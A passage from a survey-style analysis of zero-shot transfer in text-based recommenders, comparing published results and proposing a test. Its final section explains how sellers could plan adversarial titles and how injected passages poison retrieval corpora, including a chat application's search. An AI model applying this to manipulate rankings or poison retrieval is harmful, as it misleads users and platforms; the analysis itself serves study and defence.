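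Hou, Li and colleagues also found that adding descriptions to the titles did not reliably help. They suggest that a language model may already contain some of the information in the descriptions. That fits the view well, although the noise that long descriptions add could also explain the result. A high score on MTEB, the usual benchmark for text encoders, did not predict usefulness for recommendation. The correlation was negative (−0.48), though with so few encoders that could be chance.

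Sheng and colleagues plot film vectors before and after mapping. Superhero films cluster in both plots. Films with gay themes are scattered in the raw vectors but cluster after mapping, which the paper presents as evidence of preferences beyond similarity of text. But a film's theme is a fact about the film, so the cluster could reflect facts about the items rather than tastes. The plot shows that a vector made from a title contains much more than the title's words, and the mapping may have learned from the purchase data that this theme matters to audiences.

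The distinction matters for a new shop because learning W requires interaction data. With the same OpenAI encoder, the map raised recall from 0.088 to 0.137 on games and from 0.043 to 0.074 on books. The untrained vectors contained the relevant information, but plain similarity gave too much weight to everything else in them. The result therefore supports the claim that language models encode what recommenders need, but is evidence against the claim that no training is needed.

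### AlphaRec in new domains

The model that Sheng and colleagues built on this finding, AlphaRec, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network that turns 3,072 numbers into 64. It then spreads information through the network of who bought what. At each step, a user's vector becomes a weighted sum of their items' vectors, and an item's vector becomes a weighted sum of its buyers' vectors:

**e**_u⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Σ **e**ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ / √(n_u nᵢ)  **e**ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Σ **e**_u⁽ᵏ⁾ / √(n_u nᵢ)

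Here n_u is the number of items the user bought and nᵢ is the number of users who bought the item. The final vector is the average over all steps, including the starting point. If buyers of a pastry cookbook also buy alpine memoirs, this procedure moves the cookbook's vector towards those of the memoirs, whatever the cookbook's title. Training raises the cosine between the vectors of users and the items they bought, relative to random items. When trained and tested on the same domain, AlphaRec reached a recall of 0.122 on films, 0.152 on games and 0.099 on books, higher than every other method in the comparison.

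Sheng and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer by training one AlphaRec on all three of those categories and applying it, unchanged, to three datasets that share no users or items with the training data. One of these, Book-Crossing, contains book ratings from outside Amazon. The table again gives recall@20 over the full catalogue.

| Method | Industrial and scientific (Amazon) | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing |
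|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Random choice among popular items | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| UniSRec, zero-shot | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| VQ-Rec, zero-shot | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.049 |
| AlphaRec, zero-shot | 0.091 | 0.149 | 0.066 |
| LightGCN, trained on the target | 0.079 | 0.202 | 0.063 |

AlphaRec found four to six times as many hidden items as the popularity baseline and beat VQ-Rec, the best earlier zero-shot method, by 42%, 85% and 36%. The percentages printed in the paper do not match the paper's own figures. AlphaRec beat the fully trained LightGCN on industrial supplies, clearly lost to it on MovieLens, and roughly tied with it on Book-Crossing, with slightly higher recall but slightly lower NDCG. The popularity baseline looks much weaker here than in the LLMRank test, partly because the candidates differ. Most of the 19 random films in the LLMRank test are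 obscure, so a popular hidden film stands out, whereas in a full catalogue it competes with every other popular film.

Sheng and colleagues separately compared AlphaRec with LLMRank on 20 candidates. AlphaRec's NDCG@10 was 0.65 against LLMRank's 0.52 on MovieLens, and 0.64 against 0.53 on Steam. However, AlphaRec had more data, because it uses the histories of all the target domain's users when it spreads information through the network, while LLMRank receives only the history of the user it is ranking items for.

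Comparing source domains helps separate the two explanations of transfer. If AlphaRec's ability came mainly from the encoder, the category it trained on should hardly matter. This held for industrial supplies, where recall was 0.090 after training on books alone and 0.091 after training on films, games or all three categories. The source mattered much more on Book-Crossing, where a version trained on books scored 0.065 and one trained on games scored 0.041. Training on books evidently taught the model something specific to readers that the text vectors had not made accessible. Two of the three targets were also less new to AlphaRec than they appear, because it had already trained on data from Amazon's book and film customers.

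### Text vectors without recommendation training

AlphaRec combines pretrained vectors, training on source data and the target's network of purchases. The cleanest test of the pretrained vectors is in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* (Kusano, Abe and Takeoka, 2025), which involved no training and no data from other users. For each of 500 users per dataset, the methods ranked 50 candidates, three of which the user had chosen, based on one earlier item from that user's history. Random ordering would put 20% of the chosen items in the top 10 on average.

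| Method | Share of chosen items in the top 10 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to rank | 0.205 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.397 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to rank | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, cosine similarity | 0.514 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, cosine similarity | 0.536 |

These are averages over films, job advertisements and three Amazon categories. Qwen3-8B did no better than chance when prompted, while an encoder of the same size from the same family found half of the chosen items, so a prompted ranking can badly understate what a model's vectors contain. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the gap between prompting and encoding may be smaller for current models.

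The result is impressive for a system that has seen one purchase, but a good part of it is word matching, since BM25 achieves 59% of the best encoder's improvement over chance. The encoder added most on Amazon's films (0.560 against 0.367) and music (0.535 against 0.345), the two datasets where word matching did worst. When Kusano and colleagues replaced the purchase with a profile, the outcome depended on what the profile contained. Work history was informative about jobs, and the larger Qwen encoder found 52% of the positions people had applied for. Age, gender and occupation were nearly useless for films, where the same encoder found 25%, against 20% for guessing. The model therefore needs some evidence of a user's taste to apply whatever it has learned about taste in general.

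*Do We Really Need Specialization?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) disputes the need to adapt encoders to shopping. It reports that general-purpose text encoders outperform both traditional and fine-tuned models at next-item recommendation and product search. It attributes this to their vectors spreading information more evenly across dimensions, and finds that compressing specialised models' vectors to the most informative directions improves those models too. "Zero-shot" in that paper means that the encoder has had no specialised adaptation, though a recommender may still be trained on top of it. *EncodeRec* (2026) argues, in contrast, that encoders trained on broad web text are not optimised for fine-grained product attributes and specialist terms, which often decide between two similar listings.

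### TextGCN and the cost of training

If the vectors are already good, source training might even do harm. Chernov, Wahab and Novitskij (2025), in *Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP*, tested this with two variants of AlphaRec. The first, TextGCN, keeps the encoder and spreads information through the purchase network with the same two formulas, but drops the trained network, so it has no learned parameters. The second, TextGCN-MLP, adds one trained network for users and one for items on top of TextGCN.

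The table compares their recall@20. In the first three rows, TextGCN-MLP was trained on each row's domain. In the last three, one version, trained on films, games and books, ranked products from categories outside its training data.

| Domain | TextGCN | TextGCN-MLP | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films and TV | 0.088 | 0.130 | +47% |
| Video games | 0.132 | 0.158 | +20% |
| Books | 0.074 | 0.105 | +41% |
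| Software (new) | 0.091 | 0.072 | −21% |
| Musical instruments (new) | 0.025 | 0.017 | −32% |
| Office products (new) | 0.016 | 0.009 | −46% |

TextGCN-MLP, the trained version, is more accurate than TextGCN in the domains it was trained on but less accurate in new ones. Chernov and colleagues ran the zero-shot version of TextGCN-MLP only once, with settings they had tuned on books, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But AlphaRec, which was trained on the same three categories, also fell well short of TextGCN in all three new domains, scoring 0.069, 0.017 and 0.011. TextGCN even beat LightGCN models trained on each target domain, which scored 0.061, 0.018 and 0.009.

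This is the best evidence against the reusable-pattern view. It seems to contradict RecGPT, whose zero-shot accuracy rose with more source data, but RecGPT has to learn its symbols from scratch. TextGCN's cosines are useful from the start, so training can make them worse. A network trained on films, games and books learns to emphasise the directions that matter there, and may discard those that distinguish one guitar string from another. Three source domains may also be too few. The quality of the encoder probably matters too. ZESRec, which gained from source training in some domains, starts from BERT vectors, which leave much more room for improvement than TextGCN's.

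### What the target still has to supply

TextGCN needs no training, but it does need data on customers' purchases. Chernov and colleagues note that with zero steps of spreading, it ranks items by raw text similarity alone. That version's recall was 0.055 on films, 0.088 on games and 0.043 on books, and spreading over the purchase network raised it by 50% to 71%. The researchers did not report zero-step results for the three new domains, so it is unclear how much of TextGCN's lead there comes from the language model.

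| Method | Recommendation training | Interaction data used at run time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 scoring, LLMRank | None | The user's own history |
| Raw text vectors | None | The user's own history |
| Linear map | On the target domain | The user's own history |
| AlphaRec, zero-shot | On source domains | All the target's users |
| TextGCN | None | All the target's users |

AlphaRec and TextGCN therefore could not serve a shop on its opening day. They can also be manipulated through fake accounts. Unlike a raw text vector, an item's vector in these models depends on who bought the item, so a fake account can change it as soon as the platform recalculates the network, without any retraining.

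The newest system of this kind shows how unevenly text and purchases contribute. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals*, describe CoRRe, in which GPT-5.2 writes a profile of what a user may want next and an encoder turns the profile into the user's vector. An item's vector is

**v**ᵢ = pᵢ^α · norm(λ**t**ᵢ + (1 − λ)**c**ᵢ)

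where **t**ᵢ is the title vector, **c**ᵢ a weighted sum of the title vectors of items that the same people bought, pᵢ the number of buyers, and "norm" scales the result to length 1. CoRRe has no trained weights, but Kim, Kim and colleagues chose α and λ for each domain by checking them against real purchases, which the rules of the ATLAS experiments would not allow in a zero-shot test.

The table shows how many of 1,000 users had their next purchase in the top 10 of the full catalogue.

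| Method | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title vectors alone | 20 | 36 | 18 |
| SASRec, trained on the target | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| LightGCN, trained on the target | 33 | 30 | 26 |
| CoRRe | 45 | 51 | 30 |
| CoRRe without co-purchases | 34 | 47 | 17 |
| CoRRe without the item's own title vector | 40 | 23 | 25 |
| CoRRe without popularity | 22 | 43 | 10 |

Title vectors alone beat the trained SASRec in all three categories, though by only five or six users in sports and beauty, and beat LightGCN in toys. The profile that GPT-5.2 writes did not reliably improve on title vectors. Without co-purchases or popularity, matching profiles to titles gave 20, 39 and 10. Kim, Kim and colleagues explain why with the example of a customer who evidently wants a football shirt. A language model can infer this from the customer's history, but dozens of shirts fit the description, and only other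 people's purchases show which one sells.

How well a language model can substitute for data from a shop's own customers depends on what the shop sells. For toys, titles carry most of the information. Removing the item's own title vector reduced CoRRe's successes by more than half, while removing co-purchases reduced them by 7%. For beauty products, removing the title vector reduced successes by 17%, and removing co-purchases reduced them by 45%.

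## Where transfer fails and what that says about its cause

If transfer depends on shopping patterns learned from source domains, it should fail where people shop differently, and the choice of source should matter a great deal. If it depends on what the language model already encodes, it should fail where item text is uninformative, and the source should matter little. Transfer could also succeed without any understanding of item text if the recommender favours popular items or the language model saw the test data during pretraining.

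### Vectors that separate by domain

Sellers emphasise different qualities in different product categories. *LLM-RecG* (Li, Sundaram and Wang, 2025) compares two Amazon listings. The listing for a magnet fishing kit stresses strength and durability, while the one for a games-controller faceplate stresses colour and grip. An encoder tends to group items by such vocabulary, so a network trained on one category receives unfamiliar vectors when it is applied to another. The paper calls this "domain semantic bias".

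LLM-RecG corrects for it during training. The encoder is Llama 3, and the method adds two terms to *L_rank*, the usual training objective of a sequence model such as SASRec:

L = L_rank − α L_intra + β L_inter

*L_inter* is meant to pull item vectors towards the average item vectors of other domains. *L_intra* is meant to keep the items within each domain apart, so that this pull does not collapse them into one point. LLM-RecG also groups source users with similar histories and blends the typical vectors of these groups into each target user's vector. *L_inter* and *L_intra* both use the target's catalogue text, so LLM-RecG, unlike ATLAS, is zero-shot only with respect to interaction data.

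The printed formulas don't quite match the paper's description. *L_inter* turns an item's similarities to the other domains' centres into probabilities. With one source and one target there is only one other centre, so the probability is always 1 and the term is always zero. *L_intra* is highest when an item is equally similar to everything in its domain, as it is when all the vectors are identical. The code may differ from the formulas, so the experiments are a better guide to what the method does.

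The table gives the percentage of users whose next item reached the top 10 when SASRec ranked it against 100 random items. Random ranking would give 9.9%.

| Target | Source | Text vectors | With LLM-RecG | Text vectors, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon video games | Musical instruments | 34.7 | 41.6 | 64.2 |
| Amazon video games | Industrial supplies | 33.0 | 37.1 | 64.2 |
| Amazon video games | Steam | 27.4 | 29.5 | 64.2 |
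| Industrial supplies | Musical instruments | 29.9 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
| Industrial supplies | Steam | 23.2 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Steam | Amazon video games | 25.7 | 29.3 | 59.7 |

Across all twelve pairs of domains, LLM-RecG raised SASRec's hit rate by 8% to 29%, with an average of 18%. (The paper's headline gain for another sequence model moving from Steam to industrial supplies is 28.9%, but the correct figure is 31%. The paper's own table lists 28.9% for the opposite direction.) The method also improved SASRec's results by 1% to 8% when the model was trained and tested in the same domain. Since that case has no difference between domains to correct, some of the benefit probably comes from reducing overfitting in general.

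Removing parts of the method showed that making domains look alike is not enough. With the full method, a second sequence model, BERT4Rec, had a hit rate of 35.8% when transferred from industrial supplies to video games. Without the term that keeps items apart, the hit rate fell to 28.3%, below the 31.8% it reached with no correction. Without the user groups, it was 33.2%, so source shopping patterns helped, but less than the treatment of item vectors did.

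The most informative failure is the transfer from Steam to Amazon's video games. Although Steam also sells video games, all eight text-based models in the comparison, including UniSRec and Recformer, did worse on Amazon's games when trained on Steam than when trained on Amazon's industrial supplies. A shortage of data does not explain this, since the Steam set has about 520,000 interactions and the industrial one about 385,000. Subject matter has some effect, because Amazon's games were the best source for Steam, but sharing a platform mattered more than sharing a subject. This counts against the view that transfer depends mainly on the encoder's knowledge. It also limits the reusable-pattern view, because the patterns may be specific to Amazon rather than common to shoppers in general.

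### A benchmark across ten domains

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating RECABILITIES of Foundation Models*, tested 19 pretrained models on a wider range of platforms, using 15 datasets from 10 domains, including fashion, news, hotels and restaurants. Each model receives a user's history and one candidate item and predicts whether the user will choose it. One version of the test scores the item by the model's probability of answering yes rather than no, and the other by the cosine similarity between the user's vector and the item's. The measure is AUC, the probability that an item the user chose scores higher than one the user did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

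The middle column of the table shows a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on five datasets that cover the same five subjects but come from other sources, such as Netflix for video. The first column omits Llama 3 because the paper's tables give conflicting scores for it without fine-tuning.

| Target | Best of five models, no fine-tuning here | Llama 3, fine-tuned elsewhere | Best model fine-tuned on the target |
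|---|---|---|---|
| H&M (fashion) | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.870 |
| MIND (news) | 0.630 | 0.673 | 0.734 |
| MicroLens (video) | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.830 |
| Goodreads (books) | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.680 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.627 |

Without fine-tuning on the target domain, the best models scored 0.08 to 0.17 below models fine-tuned on it. Their gain over the guessing level of 0.5 was 35% to 59% of a fine-tuned model's gain. Fine-tuning on other domains closed little of this gap. It helped BERT more, which started at about 0.5 on all five targets and rose to 0.66 on H&M and 0.60 on MIND, although part of that improvement probably came from learning how to answer the question.

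Fine-tuning on another domain sometimes lowered the model's score. On hotels, Llama 3 scored 0.534 without fine-tuning, 0.615 after fine-tuning on Amazon's books and 0.486 after fine-tuning on news. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on two datasets in turn, the result depended mostly on the second, so knowledge from several domains did not simply accumulate.

The benchmark also allows a natural comparison between two music sources. Last.fm records what people play, whereas the Amazon CDs data come from reviews with star ratings. The table shows how Llama 3 performed on four targets after fine-tuning on each source.

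| Source | Steam | H&M | Amazon electronics | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | 0.936 | 0.744 | 0.541 | 0.513 |
| Amazon CDs | 0.643 | 0.626 | 0.641 | 0.606 |

The two rows differ even though both datasets concern music, so subject matter does not determine transfer. Training on listening data helped with games and clothes, while training on music reviews helped with electronics and hotels. Training on Last.fm did not help even with Amazon's CDs, where the model scored 0.505, compared with 0.560 after training on Amazon's books.

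Liu and colleagues suggest that datasets from the same company resemble each other, which fits some of their results but not the link between Last.fm and Steam. A more likely reason is what each dataset records. Steam and H&M log what people played or bought, so the task is to tell chosen items from ignored ones. Electronics and hotels have ratings, so the task is probably to tell items people liked from items that disappointed them. Favouring famous names can work well for the first task but is less useful for the second. The paper does not test this explanation, and one fashion dataset built from clicks transferred badly to almost everything, so it remains a conjecture.

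### P5 outside its home category

P5 is a language model fine-tuned for several recommendation tasks at once. In the benchmark, a version trained on Amazon's beauty products did comparatively well on Amazon's CDs and electronics but was close to guessing on news. *RecMind* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how the same kind of model transferred to two other Amazon categories. P5 had to pick out the right item from 100, so guessing would put that item in the top 5 for 5% of users.

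| Target | P5 trained on beauty | P5 trained on the target | RecMind with beauty examples | RecMind with target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 8.5% | 12.8% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Sports | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

P5 kept less than half of its advantage over guessing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that it overfits to its training domain. The loss was smaller when P5 predicted star ratings, where its average error was 11% higher on toys and 3% higher on sports than that of a version trained on the same domain. Knowledge of how people generally rate items seems to transfer better than knowledge of which item a person will want. P5 also refers to some users and items by number, so part of the drop may come from the familiar weakness of ID-based recommenders.

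RecMind is an agent in which GPT-3.5 plans its answer in steps and can look things up. It did about as well with worked examples from the beauty category as with examples from the target category, which suggests that it used the examples to learn the task's format. But RecMind can search a database of every user's purchase history and reviews in the target category, while P5 has to rely on its training, so the comparison between them reflects the value of access to target data more than it reflects transfer. Plain ChatGPT also found the right toy for 6.5% of users with beauty examples but for only 1.3% with toy examples, so the two tests probably differed in more than their examples.

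### Popularity without meaning

Bestsellers are a safe guess on any platform. A recommender might therefore seem to transfer taste when it has only learned to recognise what sells. Lin, Kveton and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Recommender Systems*, treat this as something to separate out during training. Their model, PreRec, builds each item's vector from three main parts:

**v**ⱼ = **m**ⱼ + **z**ⱼ + **d**

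Here **m**ⱼ comes from the item's text, **z**ⱼ comes from its recent popularity, and **d** is the same for every item in a domain. Like ZESRec, PreRec also includes a small correction for each item. When a product sells better than its description suggests, ZESRec can account for the extra sales only through that correction, whereas PreRec can attribute them to **z**ⱼ. In a new domain, PreRec sets **d** and the corrections to zero.

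PreRec makes popularity comparable across platforms of different sizes by dividing an item's interactions in the previous period by several kinds of average for the catalogue. With the simplest average, an item with 30 sales in a shop that averages 10 per item gets a value of 3, as does an item with 300 sales in a shop that averages 100. Lin and colleagues report that PreRec improves accuracy when transferring between countries and between platforms, with little or no training on the target data.

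PrepRec, the text-free system that beat ATLAS in most domains, is a different system from PreRec. *A Pre-trained Sequential Recommendation Framework* reports that PrepRec was about as accurate in new domains as sequence models trained on them. Within a single domain, combining its rankings with those of leading recommenders improved accuracy by 11.8%, so it had found information that they had missed. PrepRec is good evidence for the reusable-pattern view that some patterns in behaviour carry over between domains. But these patterns concern trends, such as whether a person buys items early or late in their rise in popularity.

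This explanation cannot account for all zero-shot transfer, because PrepRec needs a record of the target's recent interactions. A new shop has none, and many text-based recommenders never receive one. These recommenders could still infer popularity indirectly if the language model recognises famous titles, as GPT-2 apparently did with films. That should help most with films, games and well-known brands, and very little with products from unknown sellers, such as a phone case.

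### Reciting the test data

MovieLens-1M has been on the web for two decades, so a language model may have read the ratings that researchers use to test it. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models for this. The researchers gave each model a film's number in the dataset and asked for the title, then asked similar questions about users' details and the next film in a user's record. The last column below shows how often the model's first recommendation was a film that the user had rated in the hidden part of the data.

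| Model | Titles recited | Interactions recited | First recommendation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5% | 8.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 15.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.7% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

GPT-4o matched four-fifths of the dataset's arbitrary film numbers to their titles, which would be very unlikely unless the dataset was in its training data. It recalled 89% of the titles in the most popular fifth of films and 64% in the least popular fifth, so its memorisation also favours popular films.

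Di Palma and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that memorisation drives recommendation accuracy. Llama 3.3 reproduced the fewest interactions from memory of the nine models but was almost as accurate as GPT-3.5, while the smallest Llama reproduced three times as many and was the least accurate. Across the nine models, the correlation between interactions reproduced and correct first recommendations is only about 0.25. The correlation for titles is about 0.75, but larger models tend to reproduce more titles and to be better at most other things too.

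The lead over conventional recommenders in this test is also doubtful, because the conventional scores look too low. The best conventional recommender got the first recommendation right for 4% of users, and a list of the most popular films did so for 2%. More than half of the users in MovieLens-1M rated *American Beauty*. If the researchers hid a random fifth of the ratings, recommending that film to everybody should have been right for about 11% of users.

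Another test found almost no memorised interactions. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave models all but the last item in a user's history and asked for the last one. On MovieLens-1M, an 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded for 0.03% of users and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS for 0.22%. On book and beauty data, no model had measurable success. Di Palma and colleagues had found 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the measured rate depends heavily on how the model is asked. Neither test rules out that a model uses memorised interactions it cannot reproduce.

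Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that Llama 3 had learned from film-viewing data, but it can't be relied on until someone establishes which of two conflicting tables in their paper is right. In one table, Llama 3 scores 0.769 on MovieLens without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on any other dataset lowers the score. The other table lists 0.769 for H&M and only 0.527 for MovieLens.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled experiment in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*. To induce memorization, they fine-tuned a language model, Vicuna-7B, on a tenth of a dataset, including some of the test data. They built identical recommenders on the original and contaminated models. On MovieLens-1M, contamination raised AUC from about 0.74 to 0.96 for pairs of users and films that had leaked, and from about 0.74 to 0.76 for pairs that had not. On Amazon's books, the gains were 11% for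 leaked pairs and 1% for the rest.

Memorisation can therefore inflate scores greatly, but mostly on interactions the model has seen. If GPT-4o had memorised 9.4% of MovieLens and gained 0.22 on each of those pairs, its overall AUC would be only about 0.02 too high. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also report a 14.6% overall rise from another tenth of the data, which is more than their figures for leaked and unleaked pairs would imply.

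One result in the same paper counts against the reusable-pattern view. Training the language model on six unrelated datasets lowered accuracy on films by 12% to 26% for all three recommenders tested. Data from the review site Epinions did little harm, while data from Last.fm and Amazon's sports products did a lot. The researchers had written the Epinions data as user histories, like the film data, and the other two as lists of tags or product attributes, so the format may have done more damage than the change of domain.

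Fine-tuned recommenders also memorise their training data. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) cites an analysis of recommenders built on language models in which much of the improvement came from cases where the right item had directly followed the previous one in training. Memorising that one particular tent is followed by one particular stove doesn't help in a shop that stocks neither. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on the target domain improves accuracy so much, while fine-tuning on other domains improves it so little.

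### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would use a platform that opened after the language model's training data ended, so that the model cannot have memorised its interactions, and preferably one unrelated to Amazon. Researchers would rank the same catalogue for the same users with three versions of the item text: the original, one that keeps the descriptions but replaces brands and titles with invented names, and one that randomly swaps whole texts between items, so that a tent might carry a saucepan's description wherever it appears.

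Researchers would also need three versions of the recommender: the frozen encoder with no recommendation training, a model trained on source domains, and a model trained on the same source text with the histories scrambled. The third model can learn how listings look and what the encoder's vectors mean, but not what people buy together or in what order. It would settle whether RecGPT's improvement with more source data came partly from learning its own symbols.

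| If transfer comes mainly from | The result should be |
|---|---|
| Patterns learned from source domains | Training on real histories beats both the frozen encoder and training on scrambled ones |
| Preferences encoded in the language model | The frozen encoder does about as well as the trained model |
| Recognition of famous products | Accuracy falls sharply with invented names |
| Popularity in the target's own records | Accuracy survives the swapping of texts |
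| Memorised test data | Accuracy is much lower than on old datasets, even with the original text |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The frozen encoder might account for most of the accuracy on toys while source training accounts for most of it on groceries, so the test needs several kinds of shop. It also needs many users, because hit rates over a full catalogue are low. Distinguishing a hit rate of 1.0% from 1.2% takes about 43,000 users per model if each model ranks items for different users, and fewer if all the models rank items for the same users.

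## The view that transferable recommenders help attackers who lack target data

A transferable recommender scores a new shop's listings with the same function it used in its source domains. An attacker could therefore study how that function responds to wording in a domain with public data, prepare a product title there, and use it in a shop whose customers they know nothing about. This is not possible with an ID-based recommender, because it cannot transfer.

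In their survey, Wang, Cui and colleagues place text attacks, such as edited listings, among the most prominent new dangers for recommenders built on language models. Their judgement covers attackers with any level of access. The narrower view discussed here is that transfer itself reduces how much an attacker needs to know about the target.

### The argument as a formula

The following derivation is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose the score is **u** · **v**, and a new title shifts the item's vector **v** by **d**. The item's score for user **u** then rises by **u** · **d**. Averaged over N users, the gain is

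(1/N) Σ **u** · **d** = **m** · **d**, where **m** = (1/N) Σ **u**

To raise the average score, an attacker needs to know only the mean user vector **m**, not any individual customer. Among all shifts of length r, the best one points along **m** and gains r‖**m**‖. An attacker who cannot see the target's users can calculate the mean **m′** of users in another domain and shift the item along that instead. The gain is then

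r (**m** · **m′**)/‖**m′**‖ = r‖**m**‖ cos(**m**, **m′**)

The attacker keeps a share of the best possible gain equal to the cosine between the two domains' means.

In the bookshop from the earlier example, suppose half the customers read only about mountains, with vectors of (0.8, 0), and half only about rivers, with vectors of (0, 0.6). The mean customer vector is (0.4, 0.3). The pastry cookbook's vector starts at (0.1, 0.1), and its publisher can find a title that shifts that vector by 0.5 in any direction.

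| Domain used to plan the edit | Its mean user vector | Cosine with the bookshop's mean | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookshop itself | (0.4, 0.3) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outdoor-gear shop | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Canoe-hire site | (0, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Beach-holiday site | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |

With data from the outdoor-gear shop, the publisher gets 96% of the gain that full knowledge of the bookshop's customers would allow.

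But a higher average score does not guarantee more exposure. Suppose a book needs a score of 0.35 to enter any customer's top-K list. The edit planned on the bookshop's own data moves the cookbook to (0.5, 0.4), where it scores 0.40 for mountain readers and 0.24 for river readers, so half the customers see it. The outdoor-gear edit moves it to (0.4, 0.5), where it scores 0.32 and 0.30, so nobody sees it. The canoe-hire edit has a much lower cosine, but it gives the cookbook a score of 0.36 for river readers, so half the customers see it. The mean is a useful guide only if the gain ranks the item above competing items for enough individual users.

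### How alike two audiences are

Published results give only indirect evidence about the cosine between two domains' means. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the BERT vectors of items within three Amazon categories (art supplies, toys and tools) in *Are ID Embeddings Necessary?*. The average cosine between two different items was 0.84 or 0.85, because BERT gives all text vectors that point in a similar direction. If most categories share that direction, the means of any two domains will have a high cosine.

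Placing an item along the catalogue's mean gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because every rival item already points in roughly the same direction. For a customer with a single purchase, a typical item has a cosine of 0.85 with that purchase, while an item placed exactly along the mean would average about √0.85 = 0.92. That beats most of the catalogue, but probably not the customer's top 10, which will contain close variants of the purchase. Many recommenders also rescale the text vectors to reduce the shared direction.

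What remains may differ a good deal between domains, since encoders tend to group items by the vocabulary of their product category. Training for transfer counteracts this grouping. When Shaik and colleagues plotted 500 users from each of ATLAS's source domains, the domains formed separate clusters at first and overlapped more as training went on. Overlapping clusters have similar means, so this training may also make one shop's customers a better stand-in for another's. However, the plot covers only source domains, and an attacker would need a copy of the trained network to benefit.

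### Evidence from text search

Search engines that compare text vectors use the same arithmetic, with the query in place of the user and a passage in place of the item. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) derived the search version of the formula above. If a passage is meant to rank high for many queries, its vector should point in the same direction as the average of the query vectors. The paper's attacker has the encoder's weights and can add passages to a collection but cannot read it.

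Several results suggest that an attacker can prepare a text using data from outside the target system. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, prepared 50 passages using general-knowledge questions and added them to eight other collections. At least one passage reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in the finance collection and for 70% to 100% of queries in the other seven. Ben-Tov and Sharif prepared ten passages using web searches about Harry Potter, then reused them in a chat application that searched the text of the novels. At least one passage ranked in the top three for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the same message without optimisation.

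These results depend on conditions that a seller may not be able to meet:

- **The same encoder.** Zhong and colleagues' passages almost never worked on a different encoder. Even between Contriever, the encoder they mainly attacked, and a fine-tuned version of it, success was below 0.5%. This may be the best argument for the view, because a platform that uses a public model without fine-tuning has exactly the model that the attacker can download.
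- **Freedom to write the text.** When Zhong and colleagues had to keep a fixed message at the start of the passage, the success of a single passage against Contriever fell from 84% to 12%. A seller's listing is constrained in a similar way.
- **A narrow audience.** With ten passages on one topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top 10 for more than half of the queries on six of nine encoders. With a single passage aimed at queries on all subjects, they reached it for none. Varied users pull in different directions and partly cancel out, which makes **m** short and the gain r‖**m**‖ small.

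A specialist shop is a more promising target than a general one, because a general shop has a broad audience and a seller usually has one listing per product. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and added ten optimised passages about it to a collection of over eight million, which included promotions for established brands. The invented brand reached the top 10 for 76% of the phone-buying questions they had not used to prepare the passages, but for none when they used ten ordinary copies of the promotion instead.

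The similarity measure also affects how much an attacker can gain. With a plain dot product, a text can score higher for everyone just by producing a longer vector, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders using dot products were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. Contriever, which uses a dot product, was exceptionally easy to attack, so Zhong and colleagues' highest figures are not typical. Recformer uses cosine similarity, so a longer vector does not raise a text's score.

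### Editing titles on Recformer

In 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the founding test on recommenders, attacking four systems that read item titles, using Amazon's beauty, toy and sports products. In each category, they picked a tenth of the items at random as targets and changed only their titles. Only Recformer could rank a whole catalogue, so they measured how often the targets appeared in its top-50 lists. For the other three systems, they measured the average predicted probability that a user would want a target item.

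Four of the attacks came from research on fooling text classifiers. Each repeatedly makes small changes to a title, has the recommender score the result, and keeps the changes that help. DeepWordBug and PuncAttack change characters, while TextFooler and BertAttack replace words. Two other methods don't query the recommender. One adds words of praise to the title, and the other uses GPT-3.5 to make the title more attractive.

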